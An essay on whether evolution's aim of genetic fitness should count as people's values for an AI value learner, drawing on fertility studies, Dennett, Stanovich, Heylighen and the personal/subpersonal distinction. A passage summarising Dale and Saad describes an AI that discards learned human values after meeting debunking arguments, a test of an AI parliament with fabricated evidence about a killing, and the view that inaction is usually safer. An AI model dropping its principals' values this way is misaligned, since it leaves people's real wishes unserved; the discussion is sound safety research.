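The figures keep falling. The European Union's rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026). The United States has also reached a record low, at 53 births per 1,000 women, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *U.S. Fertility Rate Hits Record Low* (2026). In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that global fertility had probably fallen below replacement for the first time. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) notes that the United Nations' central projection doesn't have this happening for another two decades.

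Low birth rates don't by themselves prove that people aren't maximising fitness. A fitness maximiser would seem likely to have more children as incomes rise, because richer people could feed more of them. But Mace notes in *When not to have another baby* that maximising reproductive success isn't necessarily the same as maximising fertility. A couple with ten neglected children might end up with fewer grandchildren than a couple with four. Researchers have to count grandchildren and later descendants to find out whether having fewer children leads to more descendants.

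The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and three co-authors did this in 1995 with data on men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Interviewers carried out 7,107 short interviews between July 1990 and July 1993, and 1,325 longer ones with some of the same men (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002, *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*). The 1995 analysis found that the men's fertility didn't maximise their fitness. Studies of this kind, including the Albuquerque one, find that children from small families do better in education or wealth but are no more likely to survive and don't have more children. As a result, men with small families have fewer grandchildren.

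That summary comes from *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012), which also criticises the Albuquerque sample. Kaplan and colleagues call the sample representative, but Goodman and colleagues describe it as an opportunistic sample recruited at service stations. It included only men and followed their families for only one generation of offspring.

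Goodman and colleagues had better data. They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find their biological descendants up to the end of 2009. They traced 96 per cent of the original group. These people grew up in families with an average of 3.2 children and had an average of 1.7 themselves.

To estimate a person's long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues took each living descendant and calculated how many more children that descendant could expect to have, given their age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person and added up the results:

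F = r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + r₃v₃ + …

Here v is the expected number of future children, and r is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/8 for a great-grandchild. A ten-year-old great-grandchild who is expected to have two children would add 1/8 × 2, or 0.25. A 70-year-old daughter would add nothing herself, although her children and grandchildren might.

Goodman and colleagues found that F rose in almost a straight line with the number of children, without flattening even for the largest families, among people of both higher and lower social positions. If people limited their families in order to maximise fitness, F should instead have peaked at some moderate number of children. The number that would have maximised fitness was far above the 1.7 children that people actually had.

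Small families did have other advantages. People who grew up in families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more, had higher incomes and were much more likely to go to university. The benefits were largest where the parents were already well off, and weaker benefits persisted as far as the parents' great-grandchildren. Someone would have predicted small families if they assumed that Swedish parents wanted educated and prosperous children, but large ones if they assumed that the parents wanted to spread their genes.

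F counts only a person's own descendants, so it is not quite a measure of inclusive fitness. A childless aunt could in principle compensate by helping her sister, but her help would have to result in two extra nieces or nephews for each child she didn't have. When nearly everyone has a small family, few sisters have those extra children.

### Could small families pay off later?

Defenders of the fitness reading respond to these numbers by arguing that the benefits of a small family may take many generations to appear. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) describes several versions of this argument. If parents divide their resources among many children, the children may fall in social status, and the lowest-status families may eventually die out. Or a few well-provided heirs may help a family survive a crisis that wipes out poorer ones. Either way, someone with two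 children could pass on more of their genes in the long run than the number of children suggests.

For this to be true, low-fertility families must eventually turn their advantages into descendants, and Colleran finds no evidence that they do. Researchers who have modelled such scenarios have found it "extremely difficult to create" conditions under which small, late-breeding families outlast large, early-breeding ones.

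The Swedish study partly tested this reply. Goodman and colleagues found that coming from a small family did not make later generations more likely to survive or marry, and did not give them more children. Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. Zietsch, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2014), in *Perfect genetic correlation between number of offspring and grandoffspring*, studied whether the same inherited differences affect how many children and how many grandchildren people have. Yirka (2014), in *Researchers find genetic link between number of children and grandchildren produced*, reports that they used twins born between 1915 and 1929. They found a perfect genetic correlation, which means that the same inherited differences affect both numbers. If some people had inherited a tendency to have a few children who then had unusually large families, the correlation would have been lower.

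One limit of these studies is that people who have many children may differ from those who don't. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder explain that wealthier parents can afford both more children and better care for each, which can hide the disadvantages of a large family. Goodman and colleagues partly addressed this by analysing higher and lower social positions separately, but people within each group still differ in health, luck and much else. They also caution that they studied only one generation from one part of a Western country. And Sweden suffered no collapse in the decades after these people had their children, so the data can't show how small families would do in a collapse.

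A defender could therefore reply that a crisis may still come. Colleran asks how many generations we are supposed to count, and this seems to me the main weakness of the reply.

because a defender who can always add another generation never has to give it up. Meanwhile the assumption that people want prosperous children, or simply want time and money for other things, already predicts the families they have.

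Kaplan and colleagues suggest how an evolved psychology could lead to this. Hunter-gatherers hold nearly all their wealth as food energy in their own bodies. A well-fed woman conceives more easily, so extra food leads to extra children without anyone planning it. In those conditions, people who tried to gain skills and resources for themselves and their children would also tend to maximise their fitness. Money and land broke this connection because the body doesn't turn savings into births. In an economy that pays for education, the same psychology leads people to study for years, start families late and spend heavily on each child. Maya, who is 35 and saving for a nursing course, fits this description well.

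Kaplan and colleagues also propose that many people who start having children late end up with fewer than they wanted, so birth rates don't directly measure people's goals. NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) quotes Sarah Harris, a mother in Vermont who gave birth at 37 and decided, because of the cost, that one child was enough. She thinks she might have had more "in another era or another life". A value learner would be wrong to conclude that Harris wants as many descendants as possible, but it might also be wrong to conclude that one child is her ideal.

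### Soares's offers

Someone could still defend the fitness reading in cases like this, since people with small families may be short of money or may misjudge what would help their genes. Soares has proposed thought experiments that rule out both possibilities.

In one thought experiment, somebody tells you that your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art is an inefficient way of getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. They offer to replace it with a reasoning mechanism that does the job better. If you worry that losing your taste for art would make you less attractive to mates, they will raise your attractiveness enough to compensate. A fitness maximiser would accept the offer, but Soares would refuse it and expects that you would too.

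In a more extreme version, you die now and something made from your atoms works as hard as possible to spread your genes. A fitness maximiser would find this about the best offer imaginable, but most people would find it horrible. Soares, at least, would object to the replacement's goal rather than, as might seem more obvious, to dying. Soares would happily accept death in exchange for a replacement that pursued what Soares values.

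When people have and raise children, their own goals usually coincide with the spread of their genes. Suppose your children moved into silicon bodies and no longer had genomes. If you cared about them as carriers of your genes, you would think they had lost nearly all their value. Most parents would presumably still love them. You could never learn this from fertility data, because every child in the data has a genome.

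Soares acknowledges that if a small change to human psychology could greatly increase fitness, natural selection would probably have made it already. The operations in these offers would therefore have to change people a great deal, and someone might refuse them out of a general reluctance to have their mind rebuilt. That reluctance would explain refusing the operation on one's taste for art, but not why Soares would accept one replacement and refuse the other.

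The offers are also imaginary, and people are not always right about what they would do. Someone who already believes that people are mistaken about their own motives will give their answers little weight. Milder offers exist in real life, though. Some sperm banks pay their donors, whereas a man who wanted above all to spread his genes would be willing to pay the bank. The evidence that people don't maximise fitness was already strong, and the thought experiments add little to it. But they give a reason to think that better information and more money wouldn't turn people into fitness maximisers.

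### Before contraception

The behavior of people in modern societies is easier to predict if we assume they pursue their own goals than if we assume they pursue genetic fitness. Their own goals better explain their use of the pill, their small families and their likely answers to Soares's offers, and the difference is large enough to see without a formal score. The fitness assumption does predict some things correctly, such as that parents feed their own children before other people's, but so does the assumption that parents love their children.

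The answer may be different for the environments in which people evolved. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed research on populations that had not yet gone through the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. In farming populations, children in large families were often less likely to survive, but more births still nearly always meant more surviving children, so a smaller family was rarely the better strategy. Only one study found that the number of survivors fell at the highest levels of fertility. The surviving children's own success matters too. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used parish records covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and found evidence of a trade-off between the number of children and how well they did.

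In these populations, the timing of births depends heavily on the mother's physical condition. Poor food, hard work and long breastfeeding all make conception less likely, which helps women avoid pregnancies they couldn't easily survive or support. An anthropologist who treated such people as fitness maximisers might therefore predict their family sizes quite well, even though nobody has to calculate anything for this to happen.

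But another anthropologist, who assumed only that they wanted food, sex, company and healthy children, might explain most of what these people did just as well, because satisfying those desires usually led to descendants. There were few situations in which a person could get what they wanted by having fewer children until contraception, wages and schools created many more. A value learner that had observed only hunter-gatherers would therefore have had little evidence for choosing between the two readings.

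## Do evolution's purposes have a claim to count as a person's values?

Someone could accept the evidence about how people behave and still say that evolution's purposes are people's own purposes. A failing heart pumps badly, but pumping is still its function. Perhaps the function of Maya's desires is likewise to spread her genes, and they do it badly in a world of contraceptive pills and sweet shops. A value learner could then predict all her choices correctly and still be wrong about what they were for.

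One argument for this view starts from meaning. Philosophers use the word intentionality for the way one thing can be about another. The Philosophy Now interview *Minds and Machines* gives the examples of a map of Dublin, which is about how the streets run, and *War and Peace*, which is partly about Napoleon in Russia. The map is about Dublin only because people made it and use it to represent the city, so its intentionality is derived. A person's thoughts don't seem to get their meaning from anyone, so many philosophers call their intentionality original. John Searle used this distinction to argue that computers can't think, since a computer's states get whatever meaning they have from a programmer.

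Dennett argued that people, like computers, don't have original intentionality. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, calls this strategy surprising. The usual reply to the claim that only people have original intentionality is that computers can have meanings of their own. In a passage Nanay quotes, Dennett compares a shopping list in the head with one on paper. In both cases, what the items mean depends on their role in a larger scheme of purposes, and for people that scheme goes back to natural selection. If Maya's desires got their meaning from natural selection, natural selection may also seem to settle what they are desires for.

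### The sleeper and the robot

Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, tests the idea with a story. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to lie frozen in a capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after it. You could put the capsule in a fixed installation with a good supply of water and sunlight, but somebody might decide to build a freeway there. So you build a giant robot to carry you around and move you out of danger. (Plants and animals, Dennett notes, correspond roughly to these two strategies.)

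You will be unconscious for four centuries, so the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy and recognise threats. Other people's robots compete with yours, and some cheap ones survive by robbing expensive ones, so your robot has to decide quickly, on poor information, whom to cooperate with. You can't predict the situations it will face, so you can't program the best response to each one. The best you can do is give it an ultimate goal, preserving you until 2401, and the ability to work out other goals from it.

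That ability lets the robot's goals diverge from yours. It may start a project that takes a century and turns out to be a mistake. Another robot may persuade it to give up its mission for some other cause, perhaps one that leads to the first robot's destruction. All its preferences descend from the ones you gave it, but that doesn't guarantee they still serve you.

Anyone who thinks an artifact's meanings are always borrowed has to say that the robot's meanings are still yours, however far it has drifted. Dennett calls this position client centrism. He points out that people, too, are survival machines for their genes. By the same reasoning, our genes would be the "Unmeant Meaners" and our meanings would belong to them.

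Dennett thinks we should accept that the robot's meanings are as real as ours, and that both are real even though they originated in some other project. The robot has become a "locus of self-control" by facing problems during its own lifetime and more or less solving them. Plants never become one, and he says that treating a plant as nothing more than a survival machine leaves no pattern in its behaviour unexplained. The same treatment would leave a great deal unexplained in a robot that had spent a century on somebody else's cause, and it does in people too, given how few children they have.

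I think Dennett is right about this, but a value learner doesn't need his full conclusion. What a desire is for is a separate question from where it got its meaning. Suppose Maya writes "eggs" on a list because she wants to bake her father a cake. The list gets its meaning from her purposes, but it is still a list for eggs, and a friend who shops for her should bring eggs. Likewise, even if Maya's wish to become a nurse got its meaning from natural selection, it could still be a wish to become a nurse.

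The sleeper also has a better claim on the robot than genes have on Maya. The sleeper wanted to survive, paid for the robot and will die if it wanders off. If the capsule failed in 2350, the sleeper would have a real grievance, but in complaining that the robot had acquired the wrong goals, the sleeper would concede that it has those goals. Genes have "interests" only in a figurative sense, and Dennett puts the word in quotation marks in *Postscript, 1994*. A gene isn't disappointed when it fails to spread, so a value learner that helps Maya get her pills doesn't let anyone down.

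Some philosophers reject an earlier step in Dennett's argument. In another of his examples, a robot's designers can't interpret its utterances and have to ask it what it means. Dennett takes this to undermine the idea of original intentionality, but Levy (2003), in *How to Psychoanalyze a Robot*, argues that it wouldn't, even if somebody could build the robot. Fred Dretske suggested to Dennett, as a compromise, that an artifact could acquire original intentionality through its own dealings with the world but couldn't have it when it was created. Dennett sees no such sharp threshold, and thinks that the ability to respond flexibly to new situations matters more than any particular history. Maya, at 35, has both the history and the ability. If people do have original intentionality, the argument from derived purposes fails at this earlier step.

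### Do people's meanings derive from selection?

Nanay thinks Dennett misunderstands how natural selection works. If our intentionality derives from selection as a computer's derives from its programmer, then selection must at least help explain why we have the minds we have. Some philosophers of biology doubt that selection can explain any individual's traits. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait that her brother lacks. He dies young, while she survives and has a daughter with the same trait. According to Elliott Sober, the daughter has the trait because the mutation arose in her mother and she inherited it. Selection eliminated her uncle, but she would have had the trait even if he had survived.

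This part of the dispute is unsettled. Karen Neander replies that selection can explain such traits when its effects accumulate over generations, and Nanay himself has defended a version of that reply. He also grants that Dennett could rely on a weaker claim, that selection explains why a trait is common in a population. Sober's argument does not challenge that claim.

Nanay's other objection is that a thing isn't derived from everything that helps to explain it. His shirt is white partly because he managed not to drip coffee on it that morning, but its colour isn't derived from that. A programmer's work, by contrast, is enough by itself to explain why a computer has the function of doing a certain calculation.

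For selection to give Maya's heart its function, her heart must be the same type of thing as the earlier hearts that selection favoured, and Nanay can't find a satisfactory account of what makes it so. If hearts are whatever has the function of pumping blood, the explanation is circular, because function was the thing to be explained. Shape can't define the type, because a fish's heart has one auricle and a frog's has two, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent can't define it either, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but isn't a foreleg. Counting only recent ancestors would exclude the foreleg, but it would also exclude that amphibian's eyes, which do seem to be of one type with the eagle's. The two cases differ because selection kept favouring eyes for the same thing but came to favour forelimbs for something new, and relying on that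 difference brings function back into the definition.

I'm not sure how much this argument shows. It applies to hearts as much as to minds, so anyone who accepts it also has to give up the usual explanation of why Maya's heart is for pumping. Most biologists would rather accept some vagueness about types. But the shirt example doesn't depend on it. Maya's parents, her school and the price of nursing courses all help to explain her plans, but she doesn't want to become a nurse on their behalf.

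Millikan would accept that natural design gives desires their meaning. She thinks that when we say Maya wants to become a nurse, we are making our best guess about the effects of certain kinds of natural design, so she considers design more basic than intention. Dennett considers intention more basic. He thinks we interpret both nature's purposes and people's through the intentional stance, which always leaves some freedom in how to read them. Millikan's view would suit a value learner better in one respect, because she thinks there is usually a fairly definite fact about what somebody's desire is for.

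Design is more basic than intention here only in the sense that it explains intention, and that doesn't make evolution's purposes Maya's values. Physics is more basic still, and nobody infers from this that Maya values what her atoms do. On Millikan's theory, one function of Maya's wish to become a nurse is to get her to become one, so tracing the wish back to natural design doesn't replace it with a different wish.

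### The robot's rebellion

In *The Robot's Rebellion*, the cognitive scientist Stanovich puts the case for the genes starkly. He thinks we exist because building us once served the genes' ends, and that most people have this backwards when they suppose that genes exist to help people copy themselves. People don't copy themselves, because their genetic overlap with their descendants halves with each generation and is down to about one thirty-second by the fifth. He quotes Richard Dawkins's observation that Elizabeth II was a direct descendant of William the Conqueror and quite probably carried none of his genes.

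The hope of living on through one's children differs from the genes' purpose, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone with this hope wants to preserve something like themselves, and that likeness disappears within a few generations, while a gene can spread for millions of years through people who never heard of that person.

Stanovich doesn't conclude from this that a person's real goals are the genes' goals. He finds the idea horrifying and looks for an "escape hatch", which he thinks lies in our capacity to understand where our desires came from and to set our own goals. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, reviewing the book, explains why such a capacity might have evolved. A bacterium's genes may specify precisely what it does in given circumstances, as a driver controls a car. Longer-lived and more complex animals need more freedom, like a Mars explorer that is too far away for engineers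 to steer and so needs general goals and enough intelligence to pursue them. As with the sleeper's robot, the freedom that makes the explorer useful also makes it harder to control.

Prospect's *what drives the human*, another review, gives contraception as an example of people pursuing their own goal and frustrating their genes' goal. Stanovich deliberately talks as if genes had goals, to provoke. But even taken literally, this way of talking counts against the fitness reading, because people can rebel against their genes only if their goals differ from the genes' goals.

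Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, whom Stanovich attacks in the book, seem to view evolution's purposes more favourably. In *Adaptationism* (2021), they observe that the methods of mathematicians, economists and philosophers are useful for modern goals such as producing scientific knowledge and understanding markets. They argue that nothing justifies using those methods to measure human rationality. They write of the modern goals that, from an evolutionary perspective, "these are the wrong goals".

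Cosmides and Tooby have a point that a mechanism that evolved to solve one problem shouldn't be judged poorly for failing to solve another. But Maya will have to calculate drug doses in her nursing exams, and she wants to get them right. It wouldn't help her to hear that her ancestors never needed to do this. A value learner can agree with them about what her mind is good at and still teach her the arithmetic.

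### Fitness as the fundamental value

One can also try to derive evolution's purposes from biology, without a theory of meaning. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, starts from the fact that living things die if they stop rebuilding themselves. A thirsty animal, unlike a river that is drying up, will travel a long way to find water. Natural selection eliminated organisms that were bad at surviving, growing and reproducing. Heylighen calls success at these things fitness, and treats it as the fundamental value of living systems.

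Animals don't pursue fitness directly. They have what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that select among actions in advance, in place of natural selection. An animal that eats a poisonous berry may die, but one that finds it bitter spits it out and lives. Selectors that evolved later tend to work further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while sight and imagination let it avoid the bush. In people, these mechanisms include feelings, beliefs, reasoning and social norms. Heylighen describes an organism's instinctive values as its internal representation of the demands of fitness.

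On this account, Maya's sweet tooth stands in for something else, which might suggest that a value learner should serve that other thing instead. Heylighen's examples of proxies make this idea attractive. For instance, a school uses test scores to measure understanding, and teachers then teach to the test. When scores no longer reflect understanding, the school should obviously care about understanding.

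A test should serve understanding because whoever introduced it wanted students to understand. Natural selection has no aims, so Maya's sweet tooth doesn't fail anyone's aim when it reduces her reproductive fitness.

We can also ask what Maya would accept as a substitute. Somebody who ate sweets for the energy would feel cheated on learning that a packet was sugar-free, but many people buy sugar-free sweets on purpose. If Maya is happy with them, she values the sweetness, and the energy that made sweetness useful to her ancestors doesn't matter to her.

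Bitterness may be different. If Maya learned that a bitter medicine would cure an infection, she would swallow it, and if she learned that a sweet berry was poisonous, she would leave it alone. So her dislike of bitter things stands in for a goal of her own, avoiding poison, which is also the effect it was selected for. But selection favoured the liking for sweetness and the dislike of bitterness for the same ultimate reason, so that reason can't explain the difference between them. They differ because Maya wants to be healthy and doesn't particularly want the calories.

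Heylighen's definition of values supports the same conclusion. He defines them as systematic preferences, the criteria by which people consistently choose one option over another. Maya consistently chooses the pill, so by this definition fitness isn't among her values, or at least ranks below others when they conflict. He also insists that the selectors never combine into a single score. They work on different parts of a problem and over different periods, and none of them calculates Maya's fitness. He thinks people can consciously form goals from their own value systems, an ability he calls autotely. He describes the planning involved as maximising fitness, but this is hard to reconcile with the small families in the Swedish study.

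He could reply that misfires don't last. Selectors sometimes choose badly, as when an animal eats a sweet fruit that is poisonous, but natural selection weeds out organisms that make such mistakes systematically. This may well be true of contraception. If inherited differences affect how much people want children, a stronger desire for them might become more common over many generations. But that would change what later people want, and it would give a value learner no reason to treat Maya as if she already had that desire.

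### Reasons to distrust an evolved value

The evolutionary origin of a value might also be a reason to trust it less. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow wild there), but you have lost your justification for it, because the pill would have made you believe it whether or not it was true.

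Evolutionary debunking arguments put natural selection in the place of the pill. Their premises are that natural selection strongly shaped certain values and that it doesn't track which values are correct. If both are true, we aren't justified in holding those values. Some of these arguments are global. Sharon Street, for example, argues that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so the values we inherited are very unlikely to match those truths. Others are local and target only particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the habit of putting humans before other animals. All are controversial, and some critics object that the same reasoning would undermine too many of our other beliefs.

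No argument of this kind could support the fitness reading. If we distrust a value because selection produced it and selection is no guide to what is correct, we can hardly replace that value with the spread of genes just because selection promotes it.

It is also unclear how far debunking applies to someone like Maya. Her liking for sweets can't be false in the way the belief about baobabs can, and learning why sugar tastes good to her gives her no reason to doubt that it does. But if she also believes she owes more to her sister than to a stranger in greater need, that is a moral judgement, and she might hold it less firmly after reading why selection favours helping relatives. Debunking is therefore a bigger problem for a system meant to find out what is right than for one meant to find out what Maya wants.

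Dale and Saad argue that the second kind of system can't ignore evolution either. People may want their values to reflect the best available evidence, including evidence about where those values came from. Some proposals would also have an AI system serve the preferences people would have if they were fully informed, which includes knowing about their evolutionary history. If Maya read about kin selection and decided that she had been unfair to strangers, a value learner should take that into account. It should do the same if she finished reading and loved her sister exactly as before. Either way, the learner would follow her response to the evidence rather than decide for her what the evidence required.

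Dale and Saad worry more about a system that draws its own conclusions. It might learn Maya's values correctly through inverse reinforcement learning, then abandon some of them after encountering a debunking argument. Training it to respond well would be difficult, because experts disagree about the right response and nobody has a large, uncontroversial set of examples. A system that had learned to discount favouritism toward our own species because it comes from tribal instincts might go on to discount the importance of friends and family. Keeping the system ignorant of such arguments probably wouldn't work, since a capable one could find them on the internet or work them out from what it already knew.

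Dale and Saad advise that AI systems err on the side of changing too little in response to debunking arguments. Responding correctly to such an argument wouldn't make a dangerous system safe, but responding wrongly could make almost any powerful system dangerous. They suggest concentrating power in a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test the parliament, researchers might fabricate evidence that people's belief that early death is bad has evolutionary causes unconnected with any moral truth. The parliament would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. If action required a unanimous vote, the parliament would pass the test as long as one member voted against the killing. The proposal assumes that doing nothing is usually safer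 than acting, though Dale and Saad acknowledge exceptions, such as on a highway.

I also think an evolved origin doesn't by itself disqualify a value. Selection helped shape nearly everything Maya cares about, probably including the sympathy that draws her to nursing. A value learner that rejected every value with such a history would leave her with almost none. To reject only some, it would need another standard, and the natural one for a system trying to serve Maya is whether she would keep the value on reflection.

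### What the learner can use

A value learner can still learn a lot about Maya from evolution. Anyone who has just met her knows that she will want food, sleep and company and will dislike pain, largely because they know what kind of animal she is. A learner without this knowledge would have to infer even her most basic preferences, such as what she is willing to eat, from evidence like her shopping.

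Take the sweets again. Suppose a learner sees Maya buy a packet every Friday and considers two explanations. She may like the taste, or she may want energy for a weekend of studying. The purchases fit both equally well. But if the learner knows how the human sweet tooth works, it knows that people evolved to enjoy a taste, and that the energy followed without anyone having to want it. It might therefore start with odds of ten to one in favour of taste. (All the numbers here are invented.) Then the shop begins to stock sugar-free sweets, and Maya happily switches. If she is five times as likely to do this when she likes the taste as when she wants the energy, the odds become

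10 × 5 = 50 to 1 in favour of taste.

Now suppose that she refuses the sugar-free sweets and eats the ordinary ones only before exams. If this is a hundred times as likely when she wants the energy, the odds become

10 × 1/100 = 1/10, or ten to one in favour of energy.

Evolutionary knowledge sets the starting odds on what Maya wants, and her behaviour can reverse them. The calculation never treats fitness as something she wants. In this case the evolutionary knowledge even makes it less likely that she wants energy, although getting energy is closer to what the sweet tooth evolved for. To guess what Maya wants, the learner needs to know how her sweet tooth affects her as well as why selection favoured it.

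The starting odds are only as reliable as the evolutionary explanation behind them. The explanation of why people like sugar is fairly secure, partly because we can check it against how people respond to sweet things now. It is much easier to think of an ancestral advantage for a taste in music or landscapes than to show that there was one, so a learner should begin with odds closer to even.

Knowledge of design also helps a learner tell a malfunction from a preference. Suppose Maya catches a virus and stops buying sweets. Her choices suggest that she no longer likes them. But a learner with a model of what taste is for, and of how infections can dull it, would treat a failed sense of taste as a likely explanation and ask her before crossing sweets off its list. The learner gives up the intentional stance only toward Maya's tongue and nose, whereas Dennett's asylum attendant gave it up toward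 a whole patient.

A learner who finds a departure from the design still doesn't know whether to correct it. Dennett considered a similar problem in his reply to Bennett, using a vending machine that detects counterfeit coins. According to Dennett, we can distinguish the machine's mistaken rejections from its proper ones only by considering the purposes of its users. The user of Maya's body is Maya. If she misses the taste of sweets, she will want it back. Her pill also stops a part of her body from doing what it evolved to do, but she wants that effect and pays for the prescription.

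Conversely, a part can work just as it evolved to when its owner wishes it wouldn't. Stanovich calls our fast, automatic responses the "autonomous set of systems", and Prospect's reviewer notes that they often win when somebody with the best intentions is faced with a chocolate bar. Metapsychology's review of *The Robot's Rebellion* describes the remedy as using what we know about the brain and its history to arrange our behaviour so that we do what we want. If Maya decided to eat less sugar, it would help her to know that her appetite evolved where sugar was scarce and may not fade after the first packet. She might stop keeping sweets in the house, and a value learner might suggest this.

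But suppose she makes this decision every Monday and buys sweets every Friday. Selection shaped both her appetite and her ability to plan, so the learner can't tell from her evolutionary history which of them to help.

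## Do values belong to the person or to the parts of her brain?

Maya's decision on Monday to eat fewer sweets came from her brain, just as her craving did. People often talk about temptation as if the decision were the person's and the craving came from her brain, but that distinction doesn't settle Maya's case. Before a value learner can favor Maya over a part of her, it needs an account of what it means for something to belong to the whole person.

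### Pain and the nervous system

Dennett distinguished the personal level from the subpersonal level in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), two years before his paper on intentional systems. His main example was pain. Suppose Maya twists her ankle and sits down. She can tell us that her ankle hurts, where it hurts, and that this is why she sat down. According to Dennett, there is nothing more to say in those terms, and it would be odd to ask how she worked out that she was in pain. Any further explanation has to change the subject to receptors in the ankle, signals in the spinal cord, and the muscles those signals reach. Dennett called this the subpersonal level of "brains and events in the nervous system", where nothing feels the pain that Maya feels.

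In *Personal and Sub-Personal*, Hornsby (2000) traces the idea to Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who both thought that philosophers misunderstand some questions about people by looking for internal machinery to answer them.

Dennett's stances are methods of prediction, while the levels concern what one is describing, either a whole person or something inside them. Somebody can therefore take the intentional stance toward a part of a person. Vision scientists do this when they say that the visual system assumes that light comes from above. Westfall explains in *Constructing Persons* that a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below produce the same pattern on the retina, and this "assumption" lets us see one rather than the other. Maya may also believe that light usually comes from above, but she doesn't use that belief to see the bump. In some illusions, the visual system's "assumption"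 even conflicts with the person's beliefs. So a learner that has chosen the intentional stance still has to decide whether it is looking for the beliefs and desires of the person or those of a part of her.

### Reasons and mechanisms

Philosophers disagree about how explanations at the two levels are related. Hornsby and John McDowell think personal explanations are independent of subpersonal ones. A physicist can explain the pressure of a gas by describing its molecules, but Hornsby denies that anyone can explain a person's actions in the same way. When we say that Maya is saving money because she wants to become a nurse, we make sense of her saving by giving her reason for it. A description of her neurons, however complete, contains no reasons, so it can't make sense of her saving in this way. McDowell distinguishes what enables a fact about a person from what constitutes it, and brain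 science can still explain what enables Maya to plan, calculate or recognise a face.

Hornsby supports this view with an argument about Descartes, who thought that the soul moves the body through a gland in the middle of the brain. If the soul moved a hand directly, it would be doing something like moving a distant object by thought. To move the hand indirectly, it would have to know how the gland affects the hand, and nobody needs to know this to wave. Hornsby argues that replacing the soul with a piece of brain leaves the same problem, because pieces of brain don't have this knowledge either. If we ask instead how Maya moves her hand, the right answer is that she just can.

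A critic could reply that a piece of brain doesn't need to know anything to cause a movement, just as a thermostat turns on a boiler without knowing how boilers work. Hornsby could accept this and say that a hand moving isn't the same as a person waving. The critic's reply weakens the argument against brain-based explanations in general, but Hornsby's distinction matters for a value learner, because somebody could record every event in Maya's brain and still have to work out what she was doing and why.

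Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, reads Dennett differently. Everyday explanations of behaviour usually cite earlier events, as when we say that Maya saw the sweets, wanted some and bought them. Drayson calls these horizontal and compares them to explaining a broken window by a thrown stone. A vertical explanation cites a thing's parts, as when we use the molecular structure of glass to explain how it shatters. On Drayson's reading, subpersonal psychology gives vertical explanations of people's abilities.

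Maya can calculate a drug dose in her head. Drayson's entry in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (2024) describes a well-known model of the working memory that such a task requires. One component rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a third coordinates them. The model helps explain Maya's ability because each component does something simpler than the whole task. If a component did all her thinking for her, the model would explain nothing. Psychologists can divide the components again, until the parts are simple enough to explain mechanically.

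Dennett adopted this approach in the 1970s, and Hornsby thinks he abandoned his own distinction by doing so. If we can take the intentional stance toward people, their subsystems and thermostats, then the levels differ only as wholes and parts. Drayson thinks Dennett was drawing the whole–part distinction all along, and she also warns that two kinds of explanation needn't correspond to two kinds of mental state. According to some theories, Maya's desire for sweets is itself a computational state of her brain, so both kinds of explanation refer to the same thing. If so, a value learner couldn't sort her mental states into those that belong to her and those that belong to her brain.

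Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, agrees with much of this but finds counterexamples to Drayson's definition. Paul can identify flying mammals because he knows that bats are the only ones and knows what bats look like. This explanation is clearly about Paul, but it doesn't seem to cite earlier events. Psychologists also explain step by step how systems in a listener's mind determine what a speaker has said. These explanations cite earlier events, even though they are about parts of the listener's mind.

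Dänzer therefore defines the levels by subject matter. A claim is personal if it is transparently about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and subpersonal if it is transparently about a person's parts or internal organisation. "Transparently" means that the subject matter is obvious to anyone who fully understands the claim. Without this condition, a philosopher who thinks that desires are brain states would have to count every claim about desires as both personal and subpersonal.

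By this test, "Maya craves sweets" and "Maya has decided to eat fewer sweets" are both claims about the person, while "Maya's dopamine neurons respond to the packet" is a subpersonal claim. Westfall would presumably agree about the craving, since he counts a state as personal if everyday psychology recognises states of that kind. So anyone who assigns the decision to Maya and the craving to her brain is comparing a personal description of the decision with a subpersonal description of the craving.

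At the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, Marko Jurjako defended the pluralist position that there are several legitimate ways to relate the personal and subpersonal levels. He draws this conclusion in *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* after finding more than one view in Dennett's 1969 book. Dennett treats pain as Hornsby would, but he also holds that something is my real reason for an action only if an event with that content is among the action's causes in my brain. When he discusses consciousness, he replaces the ordinary word "aware" with two technical terms that have subpersonal criteria.

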